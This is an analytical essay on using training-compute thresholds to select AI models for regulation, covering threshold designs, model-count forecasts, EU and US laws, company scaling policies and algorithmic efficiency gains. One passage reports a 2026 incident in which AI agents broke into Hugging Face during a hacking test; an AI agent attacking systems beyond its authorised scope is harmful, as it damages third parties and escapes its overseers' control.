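A filter can be useful even if it is often wrong about individual models. Suppose an agency knows of 200 new models, of which 10 are dangerous, and has the staff to evaluate 20. It picks the 20 with the most compute and catches 8 of the 10.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not selected | 2 | 178 | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

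The agency has caught 8 of the 10 dangerous models, or 80%, and 8 of its 20 evaluations, or 40%, were needed. If it had picked 20 models at random, it would have caught one dangerous model on average, and only 5% of its evaluations would have been needed. The case for compute as a first filter therefore requires it to catch much more than 10% of dangerous models, but not nearly all of them. Neither Heim and Koessler nor Hooker estimates the percentage it would catch in practice.

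Additional evaluations have diminishing returns. If the agency doubled its staff, evaluated 40 models and caught one more dangerous model, it would have caught 90% of them, but only 9 of its 40 evaluations (22.5%) would have been of dangerous models.

The agency can calculate the 40% from its own records, but not the 80%, because it doesn't know how many dangerous models it missed. If there were 20 dangerous models, its records would look the same, but it would have caught only 40% of them. It could get some idea of how many it missed by testing a random sample of the models it passed over. If it tested 18 of the 180 and its tests were reliable, it would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one dangerous model if it had missed two, and a 73% chance if it had missed twelve. Finding none would therefore be some reassurance that it hadn't missed many, but the extra tests would almost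 double its workload.

### Three designs

A fixed threshold is a number of FLOP, such as 10^25, that stays the same until a regulator changes it. Developers can plan around it, and anyone who knows a model's compute can apply it.

A frontier-relative threshold is a fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning sketch a version in which the regulator looks up the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period, and the duties then apply to every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The threshold keeps up with the field without anyone amending a law. But Erben and colleagues see drawbacks: developers can't be sure where the threshold will be when they finish a model, leading companies could move it by choosing what to disclose, and it takes no account of better algorithms.

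The third design uses effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a new model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP but performs as well as older methods would have with 8 × 10^25, its efficiency multiplier is 4 and its effective compute is 8 × 10^25:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier depends on which older methods are the reference and on how the developer measures performance. Under a step rule, the developer evaluates a new model once its effective compute exceeds the last evaluated model's by a set factor.

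Heim and Koessler think effective compute suits companies, which know their own methods, but for now they advise regulators against using it. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to base it on. Effective compute based on loss is no better a guide to risk than plain compute, though it appears to be. Effective compute based on benchmark scores can jump suddenly, and developers can game it. Checking a company's figure could also expose its trade secrets.

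The table applies all three designs to six invented models. The fixed threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the frontier-relative threshold, set at one tenth of that, is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The step rule requires a fivefold increase in effective compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency multiplier | Effective compute (FLOP) | Increase since the developer's last evaluated model | Selected by |
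|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new flagship | 6 × 10^26 | 2 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 6 times | All three |
| B: update of a large model | 3 × 10^26 | 2 | 6 × 10^26 | 2 times | Fixed, frontier-relative |
| C: mid-sized, older methods | 2 × 10^25 | 1 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 times | Fixed |
| D: mid-sized, efficient | 3 × 10^25 | 10 | 3 × 10^26 | 7.5 times | Fixed, step |
| E: small, efficient | 8 × 10^24 | 10 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 times | Step |
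| F: small biology model | 5 × 10^23 | 1 | 5 × 10^23 | 2 times | None |

The fixed threshold selects four models, including C, which is far behind the frontier. The frontier-relative threshold selects only A and B. It misses D, which has half of B's effective compute despite using a tenth as much training compute. A single developer can also change which models it selects. If someone trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and a model like B would drop out.

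The step rule is the only one that selects E, but this depends on an uncertain multiplier. If another way of measuring performance gave E a multiplier of 5 instead of 10, its effective compute would have increased only fourfold and the rule would skip it. The rule also has to compare each model with the last one the developer evaluated, not the last one it released. Otherwise a company could keep doubling its effective compute without triggering a test. A new company has no earlier model to compare with, so the rule also needs a fixed starting point.

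None of the designs selects F. If a small specialised model can be dangerous, an evaluator will have to use something other than general training compute to find it.

### How many models each threshold selects

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a fixed threshold and a frontier-relative one would each select. They expect the total compute used for AI to grow about fourfold a year and divide the training portion among large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

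| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within one order of magnitude of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The top two rows are running totals and the bottom row counts only one year's models, so the 165 and the 15 are not directly comparable. Subtracting one year's median from the next gives about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028. An agency that tests each model once would therefore have roughly three times as much work that year under the fixed threshold as under the frontier-relative one, not eleven times.

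The bottom row is stable largely because of how Kumar and Manning built the forecast. They extend a historical pattern in which each tenfold range of compute below the largest run contains roughly 15 models a year. A frontier-relative threshold always covers one such range, while a fixed threshold covers more of them as the frontier moves away from it, so the number of new models it selects keeps rising.

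Actual counts have been less steady. The number of new models within one order of magnitude of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 11 models near the largest run in 2030 if trends continue, but 3 if only one or two companies keep investing heavily and 56 if many do.

The counts so far fit the forecast. Kumar and Manning cite about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 above 10^25, close to halfway between the forecast's medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. But these counts test only the first few months of the forecast. Kumar and Manning also check that their intervals contain the true numbers for 2020 to 2023, but this check is weak because they fitted the forecast to data from those years.

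Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The main projection is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent data. Both are probably too low, because the database leaves out models that aren't notable or public.

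### The case for raising the EU's threshold

Erben and colleagues would base the threshold on how many models would need evaluating. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would review it twice a year, each time setting it high enough to allow for a doubling of training compute before the next review. Their study was written for the Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

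By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would meet this target only briefly, selecting about 17 new models in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The EU would have to keep raising the threshold to stay between 10 and 20, and Erben and colleagues expect regular increases. They considered tying it to the largest training run but leaned towards a permanent expert body that can adjust it by judgement.

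A rising threshold suits an agency that wants to see new abilities first, but it works less well once the agency has found a dangerous one. For example, testers might discover that a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP can help an amateur make a pathogen. Two years later, other developers may train models with the same ability using less compute, while the threshold has risen to 10^27 FLOP. The filter would skip those models even though they would be just as dangerous as the first.

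Erben and colleagues expect this spread of abilities to models trained with less compute. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many old and harmless models. They would first rely on other tools, such as the Commission's power to designate a model that falls below the threshold. But to use that power, the Commission must first find out that the model is dangerous, and the compute threshold won't help with that.

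## Laws and company policies that select models by compute

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI models fall under their strictest rules for developers. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and requires developers to evaluate models above it for serious risks. The two states set theirs at 10^26 FLOP and mainly require developers to publish what they do about safety. By the end of 2026, there was reason to think the states' threshold was too high. In December, Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

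### The EU's presumption

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

The definition becomes stricter as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, from March 2023, is the oldest model on Epoch AI's list above that threshold, and the best models of 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4. A new model with GPT-4's compute and abilities would still cross the threshold, though it clearly wouldn't match the most advanced models.

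A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. The notice may therefore arrive months before there is a finished model to test. In the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

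The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Act's criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Outsiders can observe some of these, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for the provider to notify it.

Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, which includes the training compute, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, models count as general-purpose if they were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, images or video. In principle, the office could use this documentation to look for strong models between 10^23 FLOP and the main threshold of 10^25. But most open-source models in this range are exempt, so the office would have to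 find those some other way.

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm). They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends using compute in much the same way, as a filter and a trigger for closer attention. The EU's count of training compute includes work meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

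The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Erben and colleagues had urged it to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, but the threshold was still 10^25 when Rijo described the rules in October 2026.

### From a federal order to state laws

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It was almost five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. Companies training a model above that threshold had to tell the federal government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

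California's SB 53 kept the general threshold but not the biological one. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that keeps updating a model can therefore cross the threshold without a single run of that size. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent.

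New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its amended form in March 2026, has the same compute threshold and revenue test. Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315. Anthropic groups all three with the EU's Code of Practice as measures that require transparency.

| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Any | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
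| Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Any | Report plans and test results to the government |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans, report incidents |

A disclosure law can still lead to evaluations, because a developer that has to publish its methods for assessing catastrophic risk will find it awkward to have none, but the developer chooses the tests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its existing safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company may file one document for the law and work from another. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant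 developer couldn't game.

### The dispute over a federal threshold

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026. Anthropic had been proposing one for some time, and had changed its views on who the law should cover. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, published by Anthropic, mentioned computing cost as one possible criterion, but its example cutoffs were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year.

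In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a fuller proposal, its *Advanced AI Framework*, with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer would have to meet two conditions before the law applied to it:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

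The duties go well beyond those in the state laws. Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and, within six months of the law's passage, start giving an independent evaluator regular access to their most capable models. Compute would mostly determine which companies had these duties. A new model would need its own published test results only if it was materially more capable than the developer's earlier covered models or had weaker safeguards than a comparable one.

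Anthropic proposes that a government agency review these conditions at least once a year. It also says that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense, because dangerous models may take less and less compute to train.

On 16 October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Citing Politico, Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. If Congress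 passed it, the federal threshold would matter more than the 10^26 threshold in state laws.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the threshold the next day. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He criticized the threshold again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the cutoff. He argued that developers of much weaker systems would have to follow rules written for the strongest ones, and that rich companies could absorb the cost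 more easily than small ones.

Sacks is probably right about start-ups if the only test is a compute threshold. Epoch AI's June 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP included only 12 developers. But a well-funded start-up can already afford a training run of that size, and the price keeps falling.

The financial thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt nearly all such companies, so the objection is much weaker if the bill contains the same thresholds. But a company with $300 million in AI revenue and an $800 million research budget could then train a model with 10^26 FLOP and have no duty to test it. Anyone worried about models going untested should find that more troubling than the burden on start-ups.

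### Anthropic's disclosure about Claude

New evidence against Sacks's other point, that 10^25 FLOP is far behind the frontier, came on 4 December. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, said that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company uses, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that had pushed the frontier forward. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

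The statement, as reported, did not include totals for individual models or a full account of how Anthropic counts compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification by McCandlish that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. If so, omitting a large part of the training work doesn't explain the gap.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The rough estimate of 10^27 FLOP for Mythos could therefore still be right.

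Nesov's guesses show how far off an informed outsider can be. He first put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming that Anthropic used the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips and an 8-bit number format. After the disclosure, he changed his assumptions to about 25,000 H100s and a 16-bit format. Each change halves the number of operations, so his estimate dropped to about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. His first estimate had wrongly put the models above California's threshold, by a factor of three. The new figure is also a guess, chosen to fit what Anthropic had said.

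Nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim, and it helps the company by supporting the threshold it is lobbying for and making its researchers look efficient. But developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and the threshold would bind Anthropic too. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he can't see their figures. The claim deserves a good deal of weight because it is specific and would be risky to get wrong in public.

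If it is true, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP already does not serve the purpose Heim and Koessler gave it in 2024, which was to cover models beyond the existing frontier. California and New York wouldn't count a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model, although Anthropic would still have duties under their laws if it had trained another model above the threshold. A frontier-relative threshold at one tenth of the largest run would also miss the Claude model if the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, but the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover it.

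This weakens the case for raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, since the Commission would then lose the presumption for most of the year's Claude models. Sacks's hundredfold gap is between the proposed threshold and the largest training runs, but some of the models that advanced the frontier were less than ten times above that threshold.

McCandlish also said that reliance on 10^26 FLOP had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The report of his statement gives no compute figure for the models involved, so this is weaker evidence than what he said about Anthropic's own models. He said Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it backed SB 53 and had recommended the lower figure since June. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do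 and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

### Company policies that count multiples

A developer knows its own training methods, so it can use a more exact rule than a legislature. The first safety policies of three leading companies required new tests whenever effective compute grew by a set factor: four at Anthropic (September 2023), two at OpenAI (December 2023) and six at Google DeepMind (May 2024).

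These factors lead to different testing schedules. If a company's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a twofold rule requires new tests about every three and a half months, a fourfold rule about every seven and a sixfold rule about every nine. Scaling laws show no obvious point for retesting a model, so the choice depends on how large an unexpected gain in capability the company is willing to risk between tests.

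Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the procedure in some detail. Staff first made a preliminary assessment of a new or existing model to find out whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment. It met that standard if either of two things was true:

- Its effective compute on tasks relevant to the risks had grown at least fourfold.
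- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompting, had accumulated.

The executive in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, a model that met neither condition needed no further testing. If a model met either condition, the company aimed to assess it and decide what to do within about a month. Staff would work out how someone might misuse the model, then test it without the safety training that could hide its abilities, using the tools and fine-tuning a realistic attacker would have. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If the results were just below a danger level, the company could stop to test again after less than a fourfold increase.

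Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, on a weighted mix of data such as code and science. This measures the model before most of its post-training, so it can miss later gains. Anthropic had no good measure of those gains, so it used elapsed time to decide when to evaluate a model again for them. The interval was three months in its first policy and six months in the 2025 version.

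The second condition seems to have been essential, judging by figures Anthropic published later. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) gives the pre-training losses of the company's models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, notes that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A trigger based only on pre-training loss would have registered almost no change across the three models. The six-month condition would have prompted a new assessment, but only because the improvement took long enough. If post-training gains come faster, models will improve more within six months, before that condition prompts an assessment.

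By 2026 the companies relied less on multiples of compute. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports external review*, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced reports every three to six months on the abilities and risks of the company's models. Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to tell when a model had reached a dangerous level. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps these reports and includes a section on outside review.

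OpenAI's 2025 policy applies to any new deployment that could plausibly reach one of its danger levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's policy, now at version 3.1, defines five levels of dangerous capability.

A company can apply this kind of rule without calculating an efficiency multiplier, but the rule leaves more to judgement. Under a fourfold rule, an auditor could use the company's records to check whether it should have tested a model. An auditor would find it much harder to show that a company was wrong to see no "plausible chance" of danger in a model it never tested.

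## Efficiency gains: the same capability from less training compute

Developers need less compute each year to train a model to a given capability, because they find better training methods and prepare better data. Most estimates put the reduction at between threefold and tenfold a year, with very wide error ranges. A fixed compute threshold therefore does not keep picking out the same kind of model. Even at threefold, a threshold that matched a certain ability when a legislature chose it is ten times too high about two years later.

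On a chart of capability against training compute, better methods move the whole curve to the left. A developer can then reach the same capability with less compute, or greater capability with the same compute. Researchers express the size of the shift as a compute-equivalent gain. A method that reaches a given loss with half the compute has a gain of 2.

Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, but the name is a little misleading because the estimates also include gains from better data. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data may account for most of the gain. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text heavily, add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and spend billions of dollars on data.

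### Estimates from released models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and let each parameter and each training token count for more as the years pass:

N_eff = N × e^(n × t)

D_eff = D × e^(d × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates of improvement. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two gains multiply. If a year's progress made each parameter worth 1.5 old ones and each token worth two old ones, a developer could reach the same loss as before with a third of the compute.

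The rates were fitted to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on the same standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, usually rounded to 3, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

The true uncertainty is larger. Training runs grew while methods improved, so the regression can't easily separate the two effects. It also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's essay, a researcher who co-wrote the 2024 study accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. The essay also gives a wider interval, from 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out everything developers have since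 learned to do after that stage.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score that combines results from 38 benchmarks. They related the score to compute as follows:

S = k × ln(C) + b

S is the capability score and C is training compute. The slope k says how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe, so that only compute varied. The average was 0.168. They then worked out b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives the yearly gain on a logarithmic scale:

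e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation implies an efficiency gain of 5× a year, Llama 2 implies 4× and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different and had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from 1× to 50×. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9×.

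Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed a similar figure in 2025, about fourfold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026.

### Estimates from controlled experiments

Researchers can also train the models themselves, adding or removing one improvement at a time. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with the LSTM, the dominant language model design before the Transformer.

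They found that the gain depends heavily on scale. According to Epoch AI's summary, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain would be more than 20,000 times, or about 2.2 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72% of that gain. Most of the rest came from splitting compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues did. The other changes they tested added little.

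If the big efficiency improvements help mainly in large training runs, a developer with little compute gains less from them than a single yearly rate of improvement implies, and dangerous abilities will reach small models more slowly. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the training runs the conclusion is about, and they did not test better data or post-training, both of which could help small models a great deal.

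Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that the training compute needed for the same capability, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

### Catching up costs less than leading

The highest estimates are for a slightly different measure, how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, calls this catch-up progress. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher used a capability index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was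 57-fold, which the title rounds up to 60.

Catch-up is likely to be faster than progress at the frontier. Followers know that the result is possible and often have some idea of how the leader achieved it. They can also train on text that the stronger model produces. And the first developer to reach a level of capability has often used an enormous training run to do it, which leaves plenty of wasted compute for later developers to cut.

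That last reason also makes the numbers fragile. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute, not because training methods had improved tenfold in a week. Yet the fitted rate of efficiency gain for that level was about 30,000 times a year.

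The choice of starting model can change the estimated rate even at a well-documented capability level. GPT-4 scored 21.5, and the compute needed to reach 20 fell 8.6-fold per year after its release in March 2023. When Scher kept only the most reliable compute estimates, GPT-4 was excluded, so the record began in July 2024 and the rate for the same level rose to 40-fold per year. In image recognition, too, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that an earlier estimate could vary about tenfold depending on whether the researcher picked an easy or a difficult level.

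A commenter on Scher's post also objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to popular benchmarks or trained on leaked questions. Many newer models are reasoning models, which do extra work each time they answer, so some of the compute has moved from training to use. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, lower than the post's title suggests, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The commenter thought the method unreliable but still expected the minimum compute needed to reach one high score level to fall about 13-fold in a year, a catch-up rate well above threefold.

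| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Compute for a given loss, 2012 to 2023 | about 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Tested changes in design, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | about 2.2× | not given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Methods and data of the leading models | about 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI's essay | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× |
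| Scher | Cheapest model at each score level, 2023 to 2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |

### How far a fixed threshold drifts

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that took C FLOP takes C / g^t after t years. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, in 2026. If it improves sixfold each year, the same capability takes 10^25 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22, which is less than half of the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

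The last two columns of the table cover a more worrying case, in which a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. They show how long it would be before another developer could reproduce the ability while staying below each of the main legal thresholds.

| Gain per year | What took 10^25 FLOP takes, three years later | Time until 10^26 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
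|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16× | 2.4 × 10^21 | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The bottom row shows that compounding a catch-up rate for long gives implausible results. A single H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP in about 32 hours, and it isn't believable that one chip could train a model as good as GPT-4 in that time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give a similar warning about their own, much lower rate. Extended from 2014 to 2023, it implies a gain of about 22,000 times, which is larger than any they saw in their data. They found no compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones. The fast rates are more useful for the first year or two after a breakthrough, which is also when a regulator most needs them.

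A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run stops covering developers who reproduce an existing capability sooner than a fixed threshold does, because it rises while the compute they need falls. Suppose the largest run grows fourfold a year and training efficiency improves threefold. The compute needed for a given capability, as a share of the largest run, then falls by a factor of 12 each year. If the capability first appeared in the largest run, another developer could reproduce it with less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run at that time, and so fall below a threshold set at one tenth, after about 11 months. If efficiency improved sixfold a year instead, this would take less than nine months.

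### The first model and the ones that follow

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability, and the performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same money. In their example, the largest spenders reach a hypothetical "Capability X" first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually by academics and individuals. By then, the largest spenders have used the same improvements to move further ahead.

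The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the FLOP required, because chips also get cheaper. Suppose a training run costs $12.5 million, training efficiency triples each year and the compute a dollar buys grows by 30% a year. After three years, a developer could get the same result for about $210,000. A compute threshold accounts only for the fall in FLOP, but the number of people who can afford to train the model also depends on the price of compute.

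Ho, Denain and colleagues' figures suggest that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be roughly eight months behind. Its model would score about 0.39 lower, and the leading models have gained 0.55 a year. If the smaller developer's compute stayed fixed, better methods alone would add only about 0.3 a year, so it would fall further behind.

This is why compute is a better guide to the first model with a dangerous ability than to later ones. The first developer usually needs a very large run, and there are few of those to check. GPT-4, probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, showed abilities in mathematics and coding that earlier models lacked. But a developer with unusually good methods can reach an ability first with less compute, as Anthropic says it did with several Claude models in 2026. A later developer doesn't need a large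 run, and can stay below a threshold that the first developer's model exceeded.

Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets new methods at the same time, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Leading developers have in fact raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which slows the others down. But when a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can use its abilities immediately without training anything.

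DeepSeek, the best-known follower, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute, according to Epoch AI's essay. The essay describes this as unsurprising if efficiency improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek also learned from other companies' models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its later model V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under half of the 10^25 FLOP that triggers the EU's presumption. At $7 million to $12.5 million for 10^25 FLOP, that much compute costs about $2.7 million to $4.8 million, not counting staff, failed runs or experiments. The model scored 65.9 on the index Scher used, a level that another model had first passed about nine months earlier.

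Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make a cleaner comparison because the same developer built both. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the training compute, and did better on most tests in its reasoning mode. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to about 40-fold a year. The reasoning mode accounts for some of the improvement, and its much longer answers make the newer model more expensive to use. But the two models also performed very similarly before post-training, so most of the saving in compute seems to be real.

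These cases compare benchmark scores, and a follower that matches the leader on benchmarks may still be worse at a long cyberattack or at laboratory work. Evaluators would then have more time than they would infer from the scores. They could find out only by testing the followers, which may fall below a compute threshold for evaluation.

### Whether to lower or raise the threshold

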